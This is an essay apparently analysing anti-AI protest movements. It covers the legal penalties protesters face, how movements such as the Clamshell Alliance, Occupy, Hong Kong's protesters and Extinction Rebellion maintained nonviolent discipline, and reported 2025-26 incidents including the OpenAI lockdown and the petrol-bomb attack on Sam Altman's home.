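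She did not use the airtime very efficiently. In a few sentences she covered extinction, Gaza, surveillance, fascism, unemployment, suicide and mass shootings, and said AI executives expect to be uploaded and made immortal. The programme then turned to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers. He had much longer to argue for a law against building superintelligence, and he asked viewers to contact their representatives. Her week in jail may have helped ControlAI's campaign more than Stop AI's.

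The delay before trial did not help the Stop AI activists. Lawsuits over nuclear plants could hold up construction while the owners paid interest, but OpenAI lost nothing during the wait. The defendants spent those months under orders to stay away from the company they wanted to confront.

### Penalties and court orders

A stay-away order can restrict a protester more than a short jail sentence. Kaufmyn's seven days in jail ended in August, but the order bars her even from otherwise lawful protest, such as standing on the pavement outside OpenAI with a sign. Breaking such an order can be a new offence, so activists who keep returning face growing penalties even if their sit-ins become no more disruptive.

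Other Californian protesters have received longer sentences. Associated Press (2025) reported that Zoe Rosenberg got 90 days in jail for taking four chickens from a poultry plant. She had argued that she was rescuing them, but the jury convicted her of felony conspiracy as well as trespassing.

Protesters may also have to pay for the disruption. The Golden Gate Bridge lost about $156,000 in tolls during the 2024 blockade. KQED reported that after a similar protest on the Bay Bridge, 78 people agreed to pay a small amount towards one person's medical bill. A company can also sue, and an acquittal would not protect the protesters because civil courts require less proof than criminal ones. The risk of a lawsuit may not deter activists with no savings, but a retired teacher with a house has a lot to lose.

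A British law of 2022 made public nuisance a statutory offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a founder of Just Stop Oil, to five years in prison and four others to four years each for conspiring to block the M25. In a statement quoted by Artnet News, the group complained that the judge had denied them every legal defence and barred any mention of the climate crisis. The Court of Appeal shortened all five sentences in 2025, reducing Hallam's to four years. A jury convicted Daniel Day of public nuisance in June 2026, according to the Crown Court at Southwark's *Sentencing Remarks* (2026).

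Some British defendants have gone to prison for telling juries why they protested. A judge in London told climate protesters not to mention their motives to the jury, because he thought they wanted jurors to decide the case on moral rather than legal grounds. Prospect reports that David Nixon, a care worker, ignored him and was sentenced to two months in prison for contempt of court, and that two women who did the same were sentenced to seven weeks.

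Putting a chain on Google DeepMind's door in London would probably fall under another recent law, the Public Order Act 2023. The Act created the offence of "locking on", which includes fastening one object to another in a way that could cause serious disruption and can be punished with six months in prison. Defendants can argue that they had a reasonable excuse, but magistrates try the offence without a jury, so AI protesters charged with it could not be acquitted by a jury as Greenpeace's activists were in Norwich.

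## How movements keep to nonviolence, with and without central organisation

Courts can punish protesters only after they turn violent, so preventing violence is largely up to the other protesters. Researchers call the degree to which participants refrain from violence, even when provoked, *nonviolent discipline*. One person's violence can spoil a protest by thousands, because news coverage tends to focus on it.

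The Clamshell Alliance, the New England coalition against the Seabrook nuclear plant, was highly disciplined in 1977, but by 1979 its members were arguing about fence-cutting and gas masks.

### Seabrook in 1977

Not all the founders of the Clamshell Alliance were committed to nonviolence at first. In April 1976 a trainer from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, spent an evening with some of them. In a recollection published by the alliance, the trainer describes how they acted out a protest, playing demonstrators, police and members of the public watching on television. The exercise convinced them that violence would alienate the people of New Hampshire. When they formed the alliance that July, they required training for anyone taking part in civil disobedience.

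One trainer was enough to prepare the first occupiers, and police arrested 18 of them that August. Three weeks later police arrested 180 people at the next occupation, and the trainer began teaching others to run the sessions. By April 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook*, pairs of trainers, one man and one woman, were leading groups of 15 to 20 through five hours of discussion, songs and role play. Trainees faced pretend hecklers and learned what to expect in court, so that a harsh sentence would not make them panic.

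Each training group then became an *affinity group*, a small group of activists who prepare, act and decide together, so anyone tempted to throw something would be standing beside people who knew them. Each group had a medic, someone to watch for disrupters, and a supporter who avoided arrest to help the others, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*. Each group also chose a delegate, or "spoke", who took its views to a central meeting and brought back the decisions.

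Organisers printed nine rules on the front of a handbook supplement and forbade changing them during the occupation. Seven of them appear in Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (1977), an angry article in an anarchist newspaper. Occupiers had to complete the training. They could not run, move around after dark, drink or take drugs, damage property or break through police lines, and in a confrontation they had to sit down. These rules were easy to apply under pressure because it is easier to agree on whether someone is running than on whether they are being aggressive.

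The alliance also gave its plans to the police, the National Guard and the company building the plant. According to Fifth Estate, lawyers for the two sides agreed to narrow a court order so that it covered only the fenced core of the site. The occupiers then walked onto a car park without pushing past anyone. State troopers watched from behind the fence and threw back stray frisbees. After the mass arrests the next day, many occupiers spent nearly two weeks in National Guard armouries, where they continued to make decisions in their small groups.

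Strict admission also meant turning people away. Rudy Perkins, who wrote the Fifth Estate article, belonged to a group that wanted to join the occupation without the training. Organisers refused to give the group legal help, supplies, information or a say in decisions. Perkins also complained that trainees had practised handing fence-cutters over to the police. When the newspaper put these charges to Harvey Wasserman, an alliance spokesman, he confirmed that the alliance had excluded groups and cooperated with police. He suggested that anyone who wanted a violent demonstration could hold their own.

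Giordano (2014), who was arrested at Seabrook as a teenager, gives compulsory training much of the credit for the movement's success in *Clam Magic*. But the alliance combined training with small groups and strict rules, so we can't tell from its experience how much each contributed. The 1977 occupation was also a fairly easy test of nonviolent discipline, because the police let people in and removed them without clubs or tear gas.

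### How the alliance split

The alliance planned a much larger occupation for 24 June 1978. Downey, who attended many anti-nuclear meetings of the period, reports in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986) that more than 5,000 people had completed the training by May. New Hampshire's attorney general, Tom Rath, then offered the alliance the site for a legal rally if it called off the occupation.

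The alliance made decisions by *consensus*, so a proposal passed only if nobody blocked it. Its coordinating committee took Rath's offer back to the local groups, and they turned it down. Then newspapers began warning of a violent invasion, and all but one of the nearby landowners withdrew permission for occupiers to gather on their land. At an emergency meeting, the committee reversed the decision without fully consulting the local groups. In the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a committee member who lived near the plant defends the reversal as necessary but admits that it was undemocratic.

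The rally went as planned, and the nearly 20,000 people who came left when they had promised to. But many members felt betrayed, and some formed a dissident caucus called Clams for Democracy. The alliance could not force anyone to follow its rules, so it depended on members believing they had agreed to them. The committee weakened that belief in order to protect the alliance's reputation for nonviolence.

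The alliance found it very hard to repair the damage by consensus. In January 1979 a congress of members considered 55 proposals and passed none. That March more than 150 members took a weekend to agree that a 90% majority could decide when consensus failed. In June a group of members proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fence and wear helmets and gas masks. Opponents argued that cutting a fence was violent and that protective clothing would provoke the police. Both sides could appeal to the alliance's founding statement, which allowed methods that "put life before property". Neither side could get a 90% majority.

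The alliance agreed to endorse the occupation only if a separate organisation ran it. The fence-cutters therefore founded the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only a 75% majority to make decisions. In October 1979 about 3,000 of its supporters tried to enter the site. Police officers who had removed their badges drove them back with water cannon, tear gas and clubs. A second attempt the following May also failed. A former member of the alliance's staff writes in NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* that some protesters brought shields, bolt cutters and grappling hooks, and thinks the public by then sympathised more with the state than with the demonstrators.

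The original alliance had kept the fence-cutters' plan out of its programme but couldn't stop them from going to Seabrook. In January 1980 it narrowed its nonviolence rule, agreeing to support any protest without "violence against people", The Harvard Crimson reported. By early 1982 neither organisation was holding regular meetings.

### What research says about discipline

The political scientist Jonathan Pinckney treats nonviolent discipline as a choice each protester makes. In his model, people weigh how much they want to be violent or nonviolent, how likely the authorities are to punish them for each, and how fellow protesters will react.

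Suppose a protester values throwing a stone at 5 and standing still at 3, and being beaten by police subtracts 4 from either. If police beat half of those who stand still and 90% of those who throw stones, standing still is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and throwing is worth 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4, so the protester throws. If there is also a 90% chance that friends will shun a stone-thrower, and being shunned subtracts 1, throwing is worth only 0.5 and the protester stands still. But if police start beating 90% of peaceful protesters too, standing still is worth −0.6 and throwing is again the better choice.

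Pinckney (2016), in *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements*, tested parts of this theory on nearly 18,000 actions by anti-government campaigns in 14 countries between 1991 and 2012, all under undemocratic rule. The table gives the main results, each with the other factors held constant.

| Condition | Change in the likelihood that an action stayed nonviolent |
|---|---|
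| Government repressed all recent nonviolent actions, compared with none | −19% |
| Government made many recent concessions, compared with none | Almost −40% |
| Campaign had a hierarchical leadership | −35% |
| Campaign had more internal disagreement | +28% |
| Campaign wanted to change the regime or secede | −22% |

The figure for repression is a fall from about 98% to 79%. A single crackdown had no significant effect on the next protest, so people seem to have been responding to repeated repression more than acting in a moment of anger. Pinckney suspects that concessions made leaders overconfident or split moderates from radicals. The diversity of participants made no measurable difference.

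The result for hierarchy is surprising, because a chain of command ought to make it easier to punish people who break the rules. Pinckney suggests that people behave better when they feel that a campaign belongs to them. It's also possible that campaigns expecting a fight organise themselves more like armies, in which case hierarchy would partly be a response to expected violence rather than a cause of it.

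These data could not measure training or leaders' appeals for calm, so Pinckney compared three campaigns that brought down governments:

- In Georgia in 2003, leaders had thorough training and consistently told people to stay peaceful. When a confrontation threatened, they called off a sit-in and urged supporters to stop paying taxes instead. There was almost no violence.
- In Serbia in 2000, the trained student activists of a group called Otpor stayed peaceful through years of arrests and beatings. Fighting broke out mainly on the last day, when hundreds of thousands of other people converged on the capital.
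- In Kyrgyzstan in 2005, leaders had little training, told followers to stay peaceful only until the police attacked, and tried to hold occupied buildings. Violent clashes were common.

This is evidence for the value of training, consistent messages and a willingness to retreat, but it comes from only three countries, and other differences between them could explain the results. The Serbian case also suggests that a small group can be selective about its members, which a mass uprising can't. The leaders in Kyrgyzstan had perhaps the firmest chain of command of the three, and they used it partly to organise violence.

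Wendy Pearlman, another political scientist, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about organisation. In *Violence, Nonviolence and the Palestinian National Movement* (2012), she argues that mass nonviolent protest needs a cohesive movement, one with accepted leaders, institutions for joint decisions and a shared purpose. In a divided movement, factions compete for support by using more violence, and nobody has the authority to stop them.

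Pearlman's evidence covers 90 years of Palestinian history. In 1936 local committees and a body representing rival elite families sustained a general strike for six months, although armed bands were also active. Their unity collapsed, and the revolt of 1937 to 1939 was almost entirely violent. During the uprising that began in 1987, an anonymous leadership drawn from four factions issued leaflets every two weeks that set out a programme of largely unarmed protest. The uprising that began in 2000 had no comparable leadership or agreed goal and was far bloodier. But some villages with united local committees still held weekly nonviolent protests against Israel's separation barrier.

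It's hard to tell how much of the violence was due to division, because repression can cause both division and violence. In the 1930s, for example, the British arrested or deported many of the organisers who had held the strike together. Pearlman acknowledges that repression matters and that a united movement can also choose violence.

Pinckney and Pearlman disagree less than they seem to, because a movement can be cohesive without being hierarchical. The Clamshell Alliance had no chain of command in 1977, but its members agreed on what to do and how to make decisions. The anonymous Palestinian leadership of 1987 had no formal power over most of the people who followed its leaflets. Pinckney's finding that disagreement helps also comes almost entirely from comparing campaigns with moderate disputes to campaigns with no visible ones, so it doesn't show that a bitter split like the one in 1979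 would help.

### Anonymous

Anonymous grew out of an internet message board whose users posted without names. Anyone could call themselves Anonymous, so there was no membership to refuse or withdraw.

Anonymous had no central organisation, but it could still hold a disciplined protest. In early 2008 people using the name attacked the websites of the Church of Scientology, which had tried to remove an embarrassing video from the internet. A longtime critic of the church urged them to stay within the law, and they switched to street protests. Before the first one, on 10 February, someone posted a video with 22 rules of conduct that told people to stay calm and avoid violence. Thousands of people protested in cities around the world that day, with very little trouble. Nobody had the authority to enforce the rules, but they were easy to follow, and participants could see one another.

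People who ran Anonymous chat servers could ban troublemakers from the servers but couldn't expel them from the movement. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, people in Anonymous chat rooms argued about whether they had good enough evidence to name the officer. The person behind one popular account named the wrong man. Others who used the Anonymous name disowned the post, but the man's name and photograph were already spreading. Twitter suspended the account, so a company outside the movement had more power to enforce restraint than anyone inside it.

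Publishing a name can direct violent people to someone's home, even though it isn't violent in itself. One person can do it, whereas the occupation of Seabrook needed hundreds of people to cooperate. A rule that depends on group pressure is much weaker against an act that someone can do alone.

### Occupy and "diversity of tactics"

Occupy Wall Street began in a New York park in September 2011 and spread to hundreds of cities. It inherited consensus decision-making, hand signals and affinity groups from the Clamshell Alliance, whose methods had become standard in American direct action (Kauffman, 2015, *The Theology of Consensus*). Occupy did not adopt the Alliance's compulsory training or common set of rules, and anyone could walk into a camp and take part in its general assembly.

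Many activists of the time supported *diversity of tactics*, the principle that groups should tolerate one another's methods, which might include breaking windows. The best-known version comes from an agreement that groups made before the 2008 Republican convention in St Paul, Minnesota. They promised to separate different kinds of protest in time or space, not to denounce one another in public and not to help the police against fellow activists. The Clamshell Alliance had taken almost the opposite approach to fence-cutters.

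Occupy Oakland tested the idea on 2 November 2011, when thousands of people marched to the city's port and shut it down. Earlier that afternoon, on a separate march, people dressed in black had smashed bank windows. Some other marchers tried to stop them, and scuffles broke out. Holding two marches let peaceful protesters avoid the window-breaking, but news reports still linked it to all of Occupy Oakland.

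In February 2012 the journalist Chris Hedges called protesters who broke windows "the cancer in Occupy". David Graeber, an anthropologist who had helped to start Occupy Wall Street, replied that masked protesters were using a tactic and were not an organised group that anyone could expel. He thought calling them a cancer would encourage other protesters to attack them. His worry was reasonable, since tackling someone who is breaking a window is also violent. But protesters who promise never to criticise window-breaking in public give up one of the few peaceful ways to discourage it.

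The Occupy camps made decisions by consensus, which made it hard to pass a rule against property damage wherever a determined minority opposed it. Kauffman points out that consensus works well in small groups, but in large ones it favours people with unlimited time and lets a few obstruct everyone else. Most Occupy protests were peaceful anyway, mainly because most of the people who came didn't want to break anything.

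### Hong Kong in 2019

Hong Kong's protests began over a bill that would have allowed the government to send suspects to mainland China for trial. The largest marches had formal organisers, but protesters coordinated much of the movement through LIHKG, an online forum where users voted posts up or down, and through groups on the messaging app Telegram. LIHKG accepted only people with an email address from an internet provider or a university. This mild form of selection made it harder to flood the forum with fake accounts.

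Votes were advisory. On 21 June 2019, about 4,000 people in a Telegram group voted on whether a crowd outside police headquarters should go home. Only 39% favoured leaving, but much of the crowd left during the night.

The movement's strongest rule was loyalty. Many protesters blamed infighting for the failure of Hong Kong's 2014 protests, so they told one another not to split, and not to disown or inform on fellow protesters. Peaceful marchers and people who fought the police were supposed to be working toward the same goal by different means. The rule prevented the kind of split that ruined the Clamshell Alliance, but it also stopped protesters from publicly disavowing one another and made violence harder to restrain.

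Protesters did sometimes restrain one another. On 1 July some broke into the legislature and wrecked the chamber, but they put up signs asking people not to damage historic objects, and others ran back in to carry out the last few who refused to leave. On 13 August a crowd at the airport tied up two men from the mainland and beat one of them, a reporter. Many forum users were appalled, and the next day protesters stood in the arrivals hall with signs apologising. *Braking bad* uses posts on LIHKG to study how protesters without leaders restrain violence.

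The conflict still escalated. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets heavily, and by autumn some protesters were throwing petrol bombs. In November someone set fire to a man who had been arguing with protesters, and a 70-year-old man died after a brick hit him during a clash between protesters and local residents.

The Hong Kong public did not punish the movement for its violence as Wasow's work on the 1960s might suggest. Pro-democracy candidates won 17 of the 18 district councils in November 2019. The government had already withdrawn the extradition bill by then, though Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020 that ended mass protest. Hong Kong is therefore poor evidence that violence always reduces public support for a movement. The case does provide good evidence that a leaderless movement can lose control of violence within its ranks.

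### Extinction Rebellion's ten principles

The climate group Extinction Rebellion (XR) tried to combine open participation with a rule of nonviolence. After its launch in Britain in 2018, it allowed anyone who accepted its ten principles and values to act in its name. These include commitments to nonviolence and local autonomy. XR offered training, but during its April 2019 protests in London, people could sit down on a blocked bridge without having attended any. Police made more than 1,100 arrests during those protests, and there was very little violence.

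In October 2019 one affinity group planned to stop trains on the London Underground, which the principles did not clearly forbid. In an internal poll, 72% of voters opposed any action on the Underground, but the group went ahead. Two men climbed onto a train at Canning Town station in the morning rush hour. One of them kicked out at a man who was trying to reach him. Commuters dragged both activists down and beat one of them.

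XR's poll had shown what most supporters wanted, but it didn't give anyone the power to stop the action. "Be nonviolent" was also too vague a rule. Climbing onto a train and holding a banner is nonviolent, but trapping hundreds of commuters on a crowded platform is very likely to start a fight. The Clamshell Alliance's ban on running was a better rule because it covered situations that lead to violence, not just violence.

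XR had more success when it controlled the use of its name. It had considered flying drones near Heathrow Airport to stop flights, but many supporters objected. In September 2019 some of the people involved tried it under another name, Heathrow Pause. When XR co-founder Roger Hallam played down the Holocaust in an interview that November, XR's German branch said he was no longer welcome there. Disavowal worked better for XR than for Anonymous because XR had known spokespeople and official accounts, so journalists could tell who was speaking for it.

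### Why fast movements struggle to change course

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online organising lets movements grow before they have learned to make decisions. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and loudspeakers. This tedious work taught them to settle arguments and trust one another. A movement that can fill a square within days doesn't get that practice. It may then fall into what Tufekci calls a *tactical freeze*, repeating the tactic that made it famous because nobody has the authority to choose another or to negotiate.

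One of Tufekci's main examples is the occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013. When the Turkish government offered talks, the protesters had no agreed way to choose representatives or decide whether to accept an offer. They disagreed about whether to leave the park, and police cleared it while protesters were still there.

Leaderless movements can change tactics, as Hong Kong's protesters did constantly, moving from marches to airport sit-ins to flash protests in shopping centres. But abandoning a tactic is harder than introducing one, because nearly everyone has to stop using it, whereas a few enthusiasts can start a new one. No one in Hong Kong could call a truce or accept a partial victory for the movement, whereas Georgia's opposition leaders could end a sit-in by announcing that it was over.

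This difference matters most when the authorities make a concession or kill someone. In Indonesia in August 2025, protests that had spread through social media turned violent after police killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old delivery driver, according to Waging Nonviolence's *How Gen Z movements shared tactics and challenges* (2026). A central organisation might not have kept people calm, but it could have cancelled the next march.

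Tufekci's argument does not mean that movements need a single leader. The Clamshell Alliance organised slowly and had elaborate procedures, but it also failed to change tactics, and many of its members remained attached to occupations after the state had learned to prevent them. By 1979 it lacked a way to make decisions that most members would accept even when they had disagreed.

### Which controls survive online

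Movements can use training and small groups to keep to nonviolence without a central organisation. Five friends who met in a chat room can train together and keep one another calm, although a close group can also talk itself into something reckless, as the group at Canning Town may have done. Controls that depend on distinguishing members from non-members work much less well in movements without a central organisation.

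| Mechanism | Without central organisation | Closest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting participants | Fails where anyone can join or use the name | Organisers admit people to each in-person action |
| Training | Works, but nobody can make it compulsory for all | Local groups require it for their own actions |
| Small groups | Work, but may ignore the wider movement | Delegates who keep the groups in contact |
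| Agreed rules | Work if they are short and specific | A pledge before each action |
| Marshals | Work at events with an organiser | Moderators in online groups |
| Expulsion | Fails | Control of accounts, money and the name |
| Public disavowal | Weak if nobody clearly speaks for the movement | Known spokespeople and official accounts |

Controlling who can join in-person actions is probably the best replacement, because it recreates much of what the Clamshell Alliance did. Thousands of people can follow an online group while its organisers give the time and place of a sit-in only to the thirty who have trained for it. This makes it harder to give the public notice, which Rawls wanted, but organisers can announce the action and still limit who sits in the doorway. They can't keep strangers off a public pavement, so they may still need marshals.

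Moderators can delete threats and remove the people who post them, which also shows everyone else what the group will accept. But someone removed from a chat can start another with more sympathetic people, and the moderators then know less about what that person is planning. Moderation also works badly if volunteer moderators are afraid of seeming disloyal. The Hong Kong protesters' rule against disowning one another would have made that fear worse.

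Even in a loose network, organisers who control the bank account can refuse to pay for the travel or lawyers of people who break the rules, much as the Clamshell Alliance withheld legal help from Perkins's group. If they control the network's name, they can also tell the public which actions are theirs. Both powers depend on a few people holding the passwords and signing the cheques, so a movement that uses them is less leaderless than it may claim. Those people also need members' consent to avoid what happened to the Clamshell committee in 1978.

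All these controls work by withholding something a person wants, such as company, money, legal help or a place in the protest. They have very little effect on someone who no longer wants any of these and is prepared to act alone.

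## Threats and attacks linked to opposition to AI

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of alleged threats that the authorities linked to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. Five months later someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Kirchner had worked closely with a handful of activists, who noticed something was wrong. The man accused of the petrol bombing had posted only in two public forums, so activist groups had far less chance to intervene.

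### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Kirchner, who was 27, had led sit-ins at OpenAI and often declared his commitment to nonviolence. KQED described Stop AI as mostly a small group of people who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland, so its members knew him well. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who joined the Anthropic blockade a year later, sometimes urged him to take a breath and tone things down.

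In late October 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. According to Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting on 16 November after an argument about the wording for a demonstration. Hall says Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. By Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but complained that the movement was too slow and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Reporters could not reach Kirchner for comment.

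Stop AI responded over the next six days:

- On 17 November, according to Hall and Kaufmyn, members phoned the police with their concerns, but nothing came of the call.
- During the week the group kept Kirchner away from its money and expelled him, but stayed in contact with him until the evening of 20 November.
- On 21 November Kirchner missed a court hearing. Members found his home unlocked and empty, told the police again and warned security staff at the major AI companies.
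- On 22 November the group named him in a public statement and disavowed what he had done.

WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that shortly before 11 a.m. on 21 November, someone called the emergency services about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told employees to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left. No one was injured, and a senior member of the company's security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

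It isn't clear that Kirchner made a specific threat. Goldman reported that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and did not believe he had a weapon. But its members made some of the emergency calls, so what the police and OpenAI heard may partly have been a stronger version of the group's fears.

Goldman reported in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing. His arrest warrant covered only the missed hearing, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged him over the alleged assault or alleged threats.

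Even City Journal, which is hostile to the movement, credited Stop AI with alerting the police and publicising Kirchner's disappearance. The group waited four days after Kirchner's alleged remark about nonviolence before it warned the companies. It explained that he had accepted responsibility for the assault and had not seemed an immediate danger. That was a reasonable judgement about a friend who had apologised, but he had committed a violent assault and then rejected nonviolence, which was a good reason to warn the companies sooner. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote that they felt responsible for not seeing how far Kirchner might go.

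### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a petrol bomb started a small fire on the gate of Sam Altman's driveway but injured nobody. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who allegedly threw the bomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, threw a chair at the doors and threatened to burn the building down. He had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

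San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged the man accused of throwing the Molotov cocktail with attempting to murder Altman. He faces a second attempted murder count over a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). Federal prosecutors, who said they were treating the attack as domestic terrorism, separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law.

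The prosecution and the defence disagree mainly about whether the defendant meant to kill anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that he allegedly carried a document he had written, "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing Altman and other AI executives and investors. He also allegedly had a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

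His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best". She said he has autism and a history of mental illness, and was in an acute crisis at the time. She argued that prosecutors are exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had never been arrested before. Jenkins answered that she would have brought the same case if the victim had been any other San Franciscan.

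The fire was small, but Moreno-Gama could still have tried to kill someone and failed. If he wrote the documents, they are strong evidence of what he wanted. But California requires prosecutors to prove that he intended to kill, and jurors can consider whether mental illness kept him from forming that intention. He could also have been both seriously ill and sincerely afraid of AI, so his beliefs about AI may have played a part even if the defence's account is accurate.

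The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, and the judge agreed to a mental health evaluation (SFist, 2026). In June the police were looking for an unidentified woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and whom they suspected of helping him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). News outlets do not appear to have reported a verdict in either the state or the federal case by early December.

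### What the groups knew about the suspect

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. Goldman quotes a post from December 2025 that read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The suspect held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events.

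He had also joined Stop AI's public forum several months before the attack. According to the group, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again.

These messages look much more alarming in hindsight than they would have at the time. "It's time to actually act" could easily come from someone about to write to a senator. If moderators saw 200 ambiguous remarks a year, one of them from a future attacker, reporting them all would give the police 199 false leads and teach frightened people not to speak openly.

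Moderators could still have done more without calling the police. When a newcomer asks whether he may talk about violence, they have reason to message him privately and find out what he means. Stop AI enforced its rule correctly, but its answer also ended its only contact with him.

PauseAI banned the suspect after it heard about the attack. One of its moderators started deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI published its account of the forum exchange on 14 April, four days after the attack. Neither group has said that it contacted the police about him before the attack.

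### The shooting in Indianapolis

Also in April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis city councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers". A July Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), described the attacker as unknown.

The note is good evidence of a grievance about data centres, but it doesn't show that the attacker belonged to any group or feared extinction. If the attacker had the same local worries as most opponents of data centres, people can turn to violence over AI without hearing that it will kill everyone.

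### The groups' rules

Stop AI, PauseAI and PauseAI US all forbid violence, but they define it differently and place different controls on their protests. PauseAI counts property damage as violence. PauseAI US said after the 2025 lockdown that its volunteers sign a pledge much like the one PauseAI asks of its protesters. PauseAI US also checks protesters' signs, sometimes rejecting those that show blood or use figurative language that someone could read as a threat, and assigns one volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

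| | Stop AI | PauseAI | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful law-breaking | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Talk of violence | Bans people for it on its forum | Moderators can warn or ban people | Forbids language that could sound like a threat |
| Who can take part online | Anyone can join the public forum | Anyone can join the public Discord server | Organises in channels separate from PauseAI's public server |
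| Changes after the events | New leadership and a plan for more hopeful messages | Announced no new rules | Announced no new rules |

Stop AI changed the most, though not only because of Kirchner. Its members had elected Hall before the alleged assault, and the disagreement about gloomy messages had already begun. Hall said afterwards that the group would emphasise that a different future was still possible, "rather than just trying to scare people". By April 2026 it had five co-leaders, who said they were committed to nonviolence in both their statements and their actions.

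After the Altman attack, PauseAI promised to keep moderating its server and condemning violence. No membership rule would have stopped someone who had never applied to join. But the group could usefully have said how its moderators would respond differently to the next ambiguous message, such as whether someone would speak privately to the sender.

### Whether alarming warnings cause violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who criticises both groups, thinks people who spread panic about AI share responsibility for what the panic leads to, though she doesn't accuse them of calling for violence. She told Goldman that "the warning signs were there all along", including the lockdown. In her view, a 2024 documentary shows Holly Elmore of PauseAI US "raising the stakes about doom" by stressing to activists how little time may be left.

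City Journal similarly argues that the warning signs are a disaffected young person consumed by abstract risks, sure of being right, and part of a community that keeps raising the moral stakes. It adds that other causes can produce the same combination. The description fits Kirchner fairly well but Moreno-Gama less well, because no one has shown that he had much of a community.

Critics worry most that people who believe a company is about to kill eight billion people could come to see hurting one executive as a way to save them. But such an attack wouldn't prevent the deaths. OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, its competitors would carry on, and politicians would find it easier to ignore everyone who had asked for a pause. There are also moral objections to killing, even when it appears to save more lives.

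PauseAI replies that many people are already frightened, and that without peaceful movements they would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made the group's organising more important because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups. He points out that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

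Critics who blame warnings about extinction for violence also have to explain why only activists should be responsible. Altman signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so by that reasoning he is partly responsible for the attack on his own home, which hardly anyone believes. A sincere warning also isn't incitement under American law. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

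A warning about AI can be lawful and sincere but still careless. Warning that AI may cause human extinction and proposing a bill to reduce the risk gives listeners something to do. They are left with much less if they are told that extinction is almost certain and that ordinary politics has failed. Stop AI's 2024 press release came close to this bleaker message, although it offered sit-ins as the remedy.

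### What research on political violence suggests

Some research supports the critics. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages that used either mild fighting metaphors or neutral language. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, particularly young adults. But the experiments measured attitudes toward violence rather than violent behavior, and they didn't test predictions of extinction.

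The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko estimate that about 99% of people with radical ideas never take radical action, so beliefs alone are a very poor way to identify attackers. Almost 200 million American adults are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If one in 50 million of them became violent, there would be about four attackers. Both sides can therefore be partly right about predictability, because someone could predict that attacks would happen without having any idea who would carry them out.

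Research on motivation gives more support to PauseAI and Stop AI. Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) studied German students protesting against tuition fees, and Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought their group's efforts could succeed were more willing to join lawful protests. People who thought those efforts were hopeless were more likely to support violence and other extreme action. The studies were mostly surveys, so they can't prove that hopelessness causes violence, but the pattern matches Hall's account of Kirchner's frustration.

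The American anti-abortion movement is a useful comparison because millions of its supporters believed that clinics were killing children on a huge scale. Police made more than 10,000 arrests a year at clinic blockades in 1988 and 1989. The blockades then dwindled, partly because of heavier penalties. In 1993 an activist murdered a doctor, David Gunn, in Florida, and other murders followed.

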